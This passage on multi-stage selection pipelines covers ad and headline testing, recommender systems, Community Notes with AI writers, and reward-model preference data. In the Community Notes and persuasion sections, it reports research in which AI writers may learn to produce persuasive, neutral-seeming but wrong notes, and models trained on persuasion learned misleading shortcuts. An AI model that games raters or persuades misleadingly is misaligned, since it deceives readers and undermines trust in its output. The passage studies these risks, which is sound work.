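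Selection matters more when drafts are easy to produce. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested machine-written product titles on a large shopping platform. As more titles were added for each product, more products had at least one with a higher click-through rate than the human-written title, but the share of individual machine-written titles that did so fell from 41.0% to 25.9%.

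Lee and colleagues' predictor was poor at picking the winner. The text it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, although its top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human one. Picking the winner requires ranking the best draft above 49 others, and a large error on any draft can spoil the result. Shortlisting is easier because the predictor only has to keep the good drafts away from the bottom of the ranking.

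The table shows the difference for a predictor that identifies the better of two drafts 57% of the time, as AdLlama's reward model did. The first two columns of results assume normally distributed scores and true values. The last two show how many of the six winning emails were on Lee and colleagues' shortlists.

| Drafts kept out of 50 | Chance of keeping the best, 57% predictor | Same, random order | Winning emails kept | Expected from random order |
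|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 37% | 20% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 60% | 40% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 77% | 60% | 5 | 3.6 |

A long shortlist tolerates prediction errors mostly because of its length. Thirty emails chosen at random would include at least five of the six winners about 22% of the time, so this experiment is only weak evidence that the predictor shortlists well. However, range restriction may make the predictor look worse than it is, because it had already favoured most of the 50 texts.

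The predictor may have helped more by guiding the rewriting. When an independent model scored the drafts, the median text after one round of guided rewriting ranked above 91% of unguided ones. But the email test included no unguided AI drafts, so it can't show whether readers would also prefer the guided drafts.

When the shortlister is weak, the selection step after it also needs to be better. Lee and colleagues simulated live tests using the open rates they had measured. When the test included the ten human texts and the ten AI texts the predictor ranked highest, it never found an improvement, because none of those AI texts was better than the best human text. With 30 AI texts, it almost always found a better one after about 10,000 emails. The best slate size therefore depends on how many texts the live test can compare.

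### Thompson sampling

The live test used *Thompson sampling*, a method that sends more traffic to options that seem to be doing well while it continues to test the others. The first batch of emails gives every text an equal share. If a text then has $s$ opens and $f$ non-opens, and every open rate was equally plausible beforehand, its true open rate $p$ has the distribution

$$p\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$$

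Each ad gets a share of the next batch equal to its probability of being the best. If the shop shows two ads to 1,000 people each, and they get 30 and 20 clicks, the first ad has about a 92% chance of being better, so it gets about 92% of the next batch. The second still gets about 8%, in case its poor start was bad luck.

In a simulation of 100,000 emails with the larger slate, Thompson sampling and an equal split both found a text that beat the best human one. Thompson sampling helped mainly by reducing the average loss from sending weaker texts by about 65%, rather than by finding a better text.

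More traffic reduces noise but not bias, so if a misleading subject line gets more opens, Thompson sampling will send it to more people.

### Headline tests at Upworthy

News headlines are a simpler human-first case: editors write several for a story, and a test on readers picks one. The best-documented example is Upworthy, a US site founded in 2012. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes one of its early successes. The site replaced a video's caption, which gave only the speaker's name and his subject, with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The video drew 17 million views.

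*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then tested the most promising ones, usually about four. People therefore did most of the narrowing. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of four is on average only about one standard deviation above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of a hundred.

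The human stage still gave limited protection against clickbait, because the editors adapted their headlines to the same click test that determined the final choice. Putting people first helps more when they filter for something the automated stage ignores, such as whether the headline describes the story fairly.

Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 of the tests, covering 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word, such as "love" or "beautiful", lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average rate of 1.39%, one negative word would add about 0.03 percentage points. Click-through rates for headlines on the same story can differ much more, and in one test they ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%.

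Words associated with sadness increased clicks, words associated with joy or fear reduced them, and words associated with anger made no clear difference. Upworthy assigned readers to headlines at random, but editors chose the words, so negative headlines may have differed in other ways, although the analysis adjusted for length and complexity.

The archive also had a technical fault. Matias (2024) reports that the site's cache, which stores copies of pages, probably showed everyone the same headline for a while before switching to another, so an apparent effect of a headline could be due to the time of day. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive*, by Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole, reports that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. When Robertson and colleagues left out the suspect tests, their results barely changed.

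Clickbait headlines often withhold information, but the evidence that this attracts readers is more mixed. Of nine earlier experiments that Aubin Le Quéré and Matias reviewed, two found that "curiosity gap" headlines attracted more readers than plain summaries, three found the opposite and four found no clear difference. Their explanation is that a headline can reveal too much or too little.

To test this, they scored each headline's concreteness by averaging ratings of its words, such as 5 for "tomato" and 1.62 for "idea". Across 8,977 Upworthy tests, a more concrete headline got more clicks when the headlines in the test were vague overall, and fewer when they were very concrete. An editor trying to win a click test therefore benefits from making a headline vaguer only up to a point.

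None of this shows whether readers felt misled or came back. Upworthy's later headlines got fewer clicks than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new. Other changes at the site could also explain the decline.

A headline test would miss such harm anyway, because it compares headlines with each other over a short period. Suppose a teasing headline always gets 10% more clicks than a plain one, but a year of teasing headlines drives away 20% of a site's regular readers. The teasing headline would win every test, but the site would end up with 12% fewer clicks than if it had always used plain headlines.

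### When each version reaches a different audience

Random assignment is harder to achieve on an advertising platform. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that a platform first randomly divides users into those who may see ad A and those who may see ad B. Its targeting algorithm then chooses which users in each group see the ad, based partly on how relevant the ad seems to each person. The two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people, which is called *divergent delivery*.

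One of their numerical examples has two kinds of user, poets and quants, and two ads, one built around words and the other around numbers. The figures below treat an ad's effect as extra responses per 1,000 people:

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of its audience who are quants | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect in the test | 20 | 24 |

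The words ad works better on both groups, but the numbers ad wins the test because the algorithm showed it to more quants, who respond more to either ad. If 57% of each audience were quants, the words ad would win 23 to 20. The advertiser can't correct for the difference in audiences because the platform doesn't report which users are poets and which are quants.

Braun and Schwartz found uneven delivery in a recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer, although all the ads targeted the same audience. This gap is small, but the algorithm also uses many characteristics that advertisers can't see.

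The pattern is common on Meta's platforms. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 tests that compared ads or campaign settings. Across 86 audience characteristics, 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. Some of this was because advertisers had chosen different audiences or budgets for the two versions. Even when those settings matched, 14.4% of the differences exceeded the threshold in campaigns seeking purchases or similar actions, compared with 5.1% in campaigns seeking awareness.

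Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful. A shop that plans to run the winning ad on the same platform with the same settings wants to know how well the ad and its targeting perform together. But the test is misleading if the shop wants to put the winning slogan in its window, where no algorithm chooses who sees it.

An advertiser who wants to compare the ads themselves can reduce the problem. Burtch and colleagues recommend asking the platform to reach as many people as possible rather than seek clicks or purchases, and keeping the budget, schedule, audience and placement identical. Only three of the tests in their main sample met their strictest criteria, and those three showed no sign of imbalance. Seventeen older tests gave similar results. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) followed this advice in studying how comments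 under a post affect readers.

Divergent delivery could also have affected AdLlama's training. Its reward model was trained on click-through rates from Meta's system as it tested and optimized human-written ads. If that system showed one version to people who were more likely to click, the reward model may have attributed the audience's effect to the text. The ten-week trial avoids this problem because it randomized advertisers, so its result includes any changes in who saw the ads.

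The other two cases are less exposed to this problem because Upworthy tested headlines on its own site, and Lee and colleagues' main experiment used email, where the sender decides who gets each version.

### What each stage selects for

| Pipeline | What people do | What software selects for |
|---|---|---|
| Text Generation | Write the original ad and choose up to five versions | Predicted clicks when writing, then the results the advertiser asked for during delivery |
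| Lee and colleagues' email test | Write the first drafts and review the slate | Predicted engagement, then opens |
| Upworthy | Write about 25 headlines and choose about four | Clicks |
| Chen and colleagues' product titles | Write the original title | Clicks |

Most of these automated stages select for an immediate response, because that is much easier to measure than a sale. Suppose 3% of people click an ad and 2% of those buy. A test would need about 53,000 views of each ad to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement in clicks, and about 2.7 million to have the same chance of detecting a 10% improvement in purchases.

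Choosing ads by clicks can favor the wrong one. If 4% of viewers clicked on a second ad but only 1% of those who clicked bought, it would get more clicks than the first and produce a third fewer sales. Changing the order of the human and automated stages would correct this only if the people could tell which ads sell, and the marketers in Hartnett and colleagues' study could not.

Chen and colleagues measured revenue as well as clicks. They trained their title-writing model on the results of live tests and then used it across the platform. Click-through rates were 1.11% higher than with human-written titles, and revenue per thousand views was 1.02% higher. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that shoppers bought more. If sellers pay the platform for each click, its revenue would rise with clicks even if sales didn't.

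The shop could measure sales more directly with Meta's *Lift test*, which compares people who may see an ad with a random group who can't. Burtch and colleagues found almost no imbalance between the two groups in 3,204 such tests. A Lift test shows how many extra sales an ad produced among the people it reached. But Braun and Schwartz point out that comparing the results for two ads still mixes the effect of the ads with the effect of their audiences.

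No automated stage in these pipelines measures whether an ad damages the brand or makes readers less trusting. Only the people involved can prevent this harm, either early or late in the process. The shop's staff could reject a headline that promises a discount the shop doesn't offer, but they would have less reason to if their bonuses depended on clicks.

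## Recommender systems and editorial curation

A large video site has too many items to examine each one closely whenever someone opens the page, so its recommender usually works in two stages. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) describes pools of well over 100,000 items. Several fast models, known as *nominators*, search the pool and pass on a small number of candidates, often a few hundred. A slower and more accurate *ranker* puts those in order, and the user clicks on one or scrolls past. The faster models run first, which follows the cost rule for filters.

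Improving each stage separately doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. For example, a nominator might send the ranker nine excellent videos and one poor one that the ranker overrates. The nominator's selections are good on average, but users see the poor video. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) shows that training the ranker separately usually works well, while two popular ways of training nominators can leave the system no better than one that recommends at random.

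### The click becomes the next proxy

To the user, a recommender system is a human-last pipeline, because software proposes and a person chooses. The site then records the click and trains its models to predict similar ones. The user's choice in one round therefore becomes the proxy that the models optimize in the next, so it isn't a held-out check.

The loop can give nearly all the views to an article that readers only mildly prefer. Suppose 6% of people who see a teasing article click on it, compared with 4% for a plain article on the same subject, and the site divides each day's views in proportion to the previous day's clicks. If the two articles start with equal shares of the views, the teasing one gets 60% after one update, 88% after five and 98% after ten.

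Click records don't show how users would have responded to items they never saw, so a recommender has to keep testing items whose appeal is uncertain, as Thompson sampling does. Hron and colleagues found that a method that explores almost perfectly in a single-stage system can keep making serious mistakes indefinitely in a two-stage one, because the nominators and the ranker explore without coordinating.

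### Quick choices and considered ones

People may click on things they wouldn't choose on reflection. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 US users and collected two sets of tweets for each user, the first ten the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. They rated the emotions in each one, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

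The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. Readers did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

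The researchers then built a third timeline from the tweets that each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the reader's existing views, which would mean that considered choices have biases too. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and nobody browsed the third timeline, so the analysis doesn't show whether people would have been happier using it.

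### Pools that editors build

Some companies have people choose a pool of items before software ranks them. Spotify's *Humans + Machines* describes playlists that start with editors assembling a large set of tracks on a theme, such as a road trip. Algorithms then pick and order tracks for each listener. Editors can include more unusual music this way, because a track that suits only some listeners needn't reach the rest. Spotify gives Beast Mode and Songs to Sing in the Shower as examples of these playlists.

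The editors can also see which tracks have performed well in a playlist. If they use that information to choose the next pool, listeners' past behaviour influences both stages, and the editors become a less independent check on the algorithm.

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports a field experiment on a large German news site that measured what an algorithm adds to a pool of articles chosen by editors. The editors chose and ordered about 80 articles for the homepage. From December 2017 to May 2018, the site randomly showed readers, at each visit, either the editors' page or a version in which software filled the fourth slot. The software predicted which category the reader was most likely to click on and moved up an article from further down the page.

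In a simple comparison, the software's choices got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors' choices. When the researchers compared visits by the same reader, the software's choices got about 4% more. That comparison excludes people who visited only once, for whom the software had very little data. Readers clicked on the slot in roughly 27 of every 1,000 visits, so a 4% gain is about one extra click per 1,000 visits.

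The better chooser depended on what the software knew:

- **Readers with up to three earlier visits:** the editors got more clicks.
- **Readers with about 50 earlier visits:** the software got 18.5% more clicks, and further visits added little.
- **Six days when a coding error stopped updates to personal data:** the software got 11% fewer clicks.
- **Days with surprising political or sports news:** the editors did better on articles about those subjects.

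Peukert, Sen and Claussen calculate in the published version of *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2024) that the best combination of editors and software could raise clicks by up to 13%. Measuring clicks may undervalue the editors' work, though, if editors also choose stories for their public importance.

The software also narrowed what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this by squaring the share of a reader's clicks in each news category and adding the squares. Someone who divides their clicks evenly between politics and sport scores 0.5, while someone who splits them 90 to 10 scores 0.82. Scores rose on average, and the effect grew as people made more visits and was larger for readers whose interests were already narrow.

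So even if every article in an editor-built pool meets the editors' standards, individual readers may not see a balanced selection. The experiment doesn't test the order of the stages, because editors chose the pool in both versions.

### Creators adapt to the narrowest stage

Musicians, journalists and video makers can see what succeeds and change what they make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can attract engagement through better content or through tricks such as clickbait. Ranking by engagement produces the most engagement from a fixed set of content, but once creators respond to the ranking, it can do worse than other methods, including ranking directly by quality.

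A quality threshold changes what creators aim for. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a platform that matches content to viewers' interests and ignores quality. Creators then have no reason to make an effort, and quality collapses. If the platform adds a threshold, able creators do just enough to pass it and less able ones leave.

When selection has several stages, creators have the most reason to work on the one that rejects the most. If a streaming service's editors accept 2% of the songs they hear, and half of the accepted songs then do well with listeners, a new song has a 1% chance of succeeding at both stages. A musician who raised the song's chance with editors by one percentage point would increase its overall chance to 1.5%, while the same gain with listeners would increase it to only 1.02%. The strictest stage is therefore likely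 to face the most attempts at gaming, whether a person or a program does the selecting.

On some video platforms, the narrow stage is a trial that shows each new video to a small audience. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes producers who study the trial's metrics and design the cover and first three seconds to pass it. In its toy model, new content triples, and all the added videos are mass-produced to just pass the trial. Good content then makes up only about 7% of the top pool. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, but measuring the same opening seconds more precisely can't correct the problem. Producers who can change a title or cover after the trial can also zig-zag, satisfying one stage at a time.

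### How Community Notes selects notes

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes, other volunteers rate them, and an algorithm publishes the notes that raters with differing viewpoints find helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also written notes, but only people rate them.

The main part of the algorithm predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$:

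$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, $i_u$ is the person's generosity, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness score. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note's slant matches the person's viewpoint. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a slant between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet further conditions.

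The algorithm can favor a different note than a majority vote would. Suppose 90% of left-leaning raters and 20% of right-leaning raters like one note, while 75% of each group like another. If nine in ten raters lean left, the first note has more support overall, 83% against 75%. The algorithm attributes the gap between the groups to viewpoint. Leaving aside its other adjustments, it counts support for the first note as 55%, the midpoint between the two groups, and support for the second as 75%.

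It also marks down notes that have few ratings. If $\bar r$ is a note's average rating after the algorithm has removed the effects of generosity and viewpoint, and $k$ is the number of ratings, then

$$i_n=\bar r\,\frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

To reach 0.40, a note with ten ratings needs an average of 0.76, while one with a hundred needs 0.44. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but it also holds back good notes. X publishes only about 9% of notes. Laprevotte found that about a third of the unpublished notes that met the main scorer's other conditions would pass if they received enough further ratings like those they already had.

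Requiring agreement across viewpoints protects against errors that only one side makes, but does little about errors that both sides share, such as trusting a note because it is well written. Coordinated raters can also exploit the rule. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a group making up 5–20% of raters suppressed helpful notes, and other work in which accounts gained influence by faking agreement across political lines.

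### AI writers that learn what raters like

Before Community Notes had AI writers, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed training them on the community's ratings. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, and developers would train the writer to raise the resulting helpfulness score. The team, which included members of X's Community Notes staff, warned that such a writer might learn to produce notes that were persuasive and apparently neutral but wrong, and that notes might converge on a bland, inoffensive style.

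*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports related evidence from persuasion experiments, in which models trained only on whether they persuaded someone learned misleading shortcuts. Showing a model honest examples before this training helped at first, but the model quickly returned to misleading strategies as training continued.

X's team now runs an AI writer that relies heavily on predicted ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how this Community Writer works:

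1. A model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note.
2. Two language models research the post and write up to three drafts each. One of them has had extra training on what people previously found helpful.
3. A scoring model, trained on past ratings and outcomes, picks the best draft from each.
4. Further models reject drafts with weak sources or a low chance of success with raters.
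5. Once people start rating a note, another model deletes it if it seems unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

X also lets more successful AI writers submit more notes. A writer's *hit rate* is the share of its recent notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using 22% of all ratings. It may be writing better notes, or it may have learned what raters like. Ratings alone can't show which, because the writer has adapted to the raters.

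### What the data from 2025 and 2026 show

AI writers quickly took over much of the note writing. An early analysis reported by Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes shown publicly each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to the news site Indicator. When so few contributors write half the published notes, a blind spot in one of them can affect a large share.

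According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. Some of that gap may reflect the choice of posts, since AI and human writers mostly chose different ones. When raters marked an AI note unhelpful, their most common reason was that the post didn't need a note, as when an AI fact-checked a joke.

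In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right.

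People can also help to revise AI notes. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which an AI writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Helpfulness scores generally rose with revision, most of all when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But these notes were published less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. The same community guides the revisions and rates the results, so scores may have risen partly because the AI adapted to that community's tastes. However, the AI adopted suggestions that corrected facts or added context more readily than others, which is some reason to think the notes really improved.

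These studies measure success through ratings, but a helpful rating doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check 634 human-written health notes that raters had found helpful. It classified 89% as citing relevant evidence, but only 75% as also representing that evidence correctly. After two experts reviewed 89 of the failures, the researchers concluded that raters often reward fluent writing over factual care. Miller and colleagues cite a more favourable study, which found that 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The two results may be compatible, because a note can be true even if its source doesn't support it.

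AI writing doesn't necessarily make notes less accurate. In Wu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 model researched and wrote its own notes for the same 634 posts, and 94% passed both checks. That test doesn't show what happens when developers train an AI writer to get good ratings. To find out, X could ask specialists to check a random sample of published notes and keep their verdicts out of the writers' training data.

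## Preference data and the choice between models

Collecting the preference data for a reward model takes a small pipeline of its own. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, a rule selects two of them, a person picks the better one, and the reward model trains on the pick. Many reward models assume that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

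where $r$ is the reward model's score. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the change is larger when the pick was more surprising. A pick to which the reward model had given a 99% chance teaches it very little.

### Which pairs people see

One way to save people's time is to show them only the two responses that the current reward model scores highest. This is a human-last pipeline, and it hides the reward model's errors on the responses it rejects.

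In the earlier six-draft example, the staff see only E and F and pick E. Suppose the proxy scores come from a reward model, which also ranks E above F. The shop would record perfect agreement between the staff and the reward model, even though their rankings differ on the other 14 of the 15 possible pairs.

If the shop showed the staff A and E instead, the reward model would give E a 99.8% chance of winning. The staff would pick A, which would give the reward model a large error to learn from. Choosing even a tenth of the pairs at random would help, because nine of the 15 possible pairs include A or B, the two best drafts.

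Even a random pair can contain only responses the language model writes, and training may lead the model to write responses unlike any in the old comparisons. Developers therefore often collect new comparisons from the current model and retrain the reward model on them. If the language model has started inventing citations, for example, people can now reject the responses that contain them.

This doesn't always work. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that retraining on the current model's outputs can reinforce a reward model's blind spots. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed, although the outputs it encourages will become the reward model's next training data. They propose correcting the reward for this effect. In a simplified version, the language model trains on

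$$r-\gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the true value and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how strongly the output's score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward for outputs that the reward model overrates and raises it for those it underrates, most of all where retraining would change the score a lot.

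In a simulation with a known true value, standard training first moved towards the best output and then drifted away, while corrected training reached it. The drift was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true value. A larger reward model could make standard training work much better.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model for 500 rounds, using another language model in place of human judges. A version of the correction that used this judge when choosing outputs beat standard training on 440 questions and lost on 256. Developers couldn't normally use that version, because it needs the judge's evaluation of every candidate. A version that estimated the reward model's errors from its last two updates won 242 and lost 201, with 374 ties. Chance would produce a lead at least that large about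 3% of the time.

### A small verified set, extended by machines

People can also first check a small set of comparisons, which automated judges then use as a guide. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI built a dataset this way. They gathered 40 million existing comparisons, kept 26 million and trained eight reward models on those 26 million.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million comparisons. People verified some of the labels, and language models labelled other comparisons after seeing similar examples that people had verified. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labelled comparisons and tested it on the human-verified ones. They then retrieved new comparisons similar to those it got wrong or was less confident about. If the reward model gave the correct response a probability $p$ of one half or less, they retrieved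 eight. Otherwise they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. This directed labelling effort to comparisons the reward model judged poorly, which people would tend to miss if they were shown only the responses it scored highest.

The second stage was fully automated. If the reward model agreed with a comparison's existing label, the pipeline could keep the label without further checking. If it disagreed, language models were used to judge the comparison. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified comparisons, also filtered the data. An error shared by the original label and the reward models can still pass through.

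Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in all. The final dataset has 26 million comparisons, so there was only about one human label for every 260. At the reported cost of \$0.10 to \$0.70 per comparison, the human labels would have cost \$10,000 to \$70,000, and having people label all 26 million would have cost \$2.6 million to \$18 million.

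Much of the quality came from the small human-verified part of the data. In a test of the first round, filtering new comparisons with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples added 0.9 points to the score from language models alone. Adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the starting model.

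But people needed help to make good judgements:

| What the annotators had | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also machine-written notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

The three groups of labels covered different comparisons, and that difference alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. It may account for all of the first gain, but the last gain is too large to explain this way.

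The main version of the finished reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. It agreed with human judges 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. In best-of-n tests, nearly all the new reward models picked better responses as the number to choose from grew.

Liu and colleagues also trained an experimental version on additional comparisons from the discarded pool, with the labels reversed, and it scored higher, at 88.6. This suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, but the researchers could not afford to check the pool. The benchmarks may also reward some of the preferences that the pipeline built in.

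Language models drafted the notes that people used to judge each comparison, so the arrangement isn't purely human-first. Annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial cases and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the reward model may have learned least about the questions on which people disagree most. Any bias the annotators shared would also spread, since each of their labels could guide many automated ones.

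### When users' picks train the next model

Users can create training data without meaning to. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for a prompt, and users can ask for a larger version of one they like. The dataset JourneyDB contains such enlarged images, which other developers can use for training. The user's pick is the final selection step for that image, but it also helps determine what later models produce.

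Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when this loop repeats. Suppose the current model produces output $x$ with probability $p_t(x)$, users choose between two outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the next model learns to reproduce the chosen outputs exactly. Then

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\sum_y p_t(y)\,\frac{2e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}$$

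Each output's probability is multiplied by twice its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, so an output that wins more than half the time becomes more common.

Suppose a model writes teasing headlines 20% of the time and plain ones the rest, and users pick the teasing headline in 75% of mixed pairs. A teasing headline is paired with another teasing one 20% of the time and wins half of those pairings. It is paired with a plain one 80% of the time and wins three quarters of those. Its chance of winning is $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.75=0.7$, so its share rises to $0.2\times1.4=28\%$. In the next round its chance of winning is 0.68, and its share rises to $0.28\times1.36\approx38\%$. After ten rounds its share is 98.6%.

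Nobody has trained a reward model or asked for teasing headlines. Yet Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises towards its maximum and its variance falls to zero. The argument is short for two options. Write $u$ and $v$ for their values of $e^r$. The winner's expected value exceeds the average of the two by

$$\frac{u^2+v^2}{u+v}-\frac{u+v}{2}=\frac{(u-v)^2}{2(u+v)}$$

This is positive whenever users prefer one option to the other. Progress therefore stops only when the model's outputs all appeal to users equally.

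The theorem assumes that preferences stay fixed, that rewards have an upper limit, and that the first model sometimes produces outputs near that limit. It applies only to the reward implied by users' picks. If plain headlines have a true value of 0.8 and teasing ones 0.4, average true value falls from 0.72 to 0.41 over the ten rounds.

The result also matters to the earlier dispute about filtering and training, because filtering changes the next model if that model is trained on the outputs that pass the filter. If each user chooses from a very large number of outputs, $t$ rounds of retraining on the chosen outputs give the same result as ideal RLHF with a penalty of strength $\beta=1/t$.

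Mixing in *reference data*, such as human-made work or outputs from the original model, limits this drift. The share of teasing headlines settles at about 31% if half of each round's training data comes from the original headline model, and at 83% if only a tenth does.

Ferbach and colleagues found similar behaviour with small images of ten kinds of object, using an image classifier to simulate the picks. When the picks favoured planes, nearly all the outputs became planes. When they favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the object, the proportions of the ten kinds also became increasingly unequal. When two thirds of the training images were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose.

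### Preferences that change with exposure

Users may come to like what they see most often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent users' tastes as a vector $w_t$ that moves towards the average features of the model's latest outputs, $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

Here $\beta$ is the speed at which tastes adapt. Without reference data, any output whose features differ from those of every other output can become the only one left if its early lead is large enough. Users' picks would then reflect what the model happened to show them early on. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same outcome from every starting point.

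In the image experiments, a model whose simulated users first preferred planes produced more than 95% planes after 20 rounds, and one whose users first preferred cats moved towards cats. With 90% reference images, both models kept all ten kinds of image in nearly equal proportions.

These experiments provide little evidence about changing tastes, because preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the current outputs in each round. Fixed preferences would probably have given much the same result. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover the stable runs. With the settings used, it applies only if users' picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, and in those runs they made up 10%.

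The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of image to keep at least an 8% share. When half the training data was drawn equally from all ten kinds, the four ended with shares between 5.9% and 7.7%. A reference set designed to protect them kept all four above 8%, although it supplied only a third of the training data. The total cost was about 7% higher because the protected images were more expensive to collect.

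### Several models learning from each other

Models also train on each other's outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that when this happens, giving a model more human-picked data can make it worse by its own users' standards.

Some of the human-picked data used to train a model may come from people whose preferences differ from those of its users. In one experiment, one image model's users preferred warm colours and another's preferred cool ones. Increasing the human-picked share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60% raised its reward when up to 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting where more of the synthetic data came from the cool model.

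Feedback between models can also reverse the effect of good picks. Suppose human picks make a caption model's text one unit clearer but three units less detailed. An image model trains on those captions, and its images feed back into the caption model, so that each lost unit of detail reduces clarity by half a unit. Clarity then changes by $1-1.5=-0.5$, even though the picks favoured clear captions. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of the same reversal, but repeated training would diverge with their numbers. Their simulations are better evidence, because more picks for one model lowered the other's reward when the two were strongly linked.

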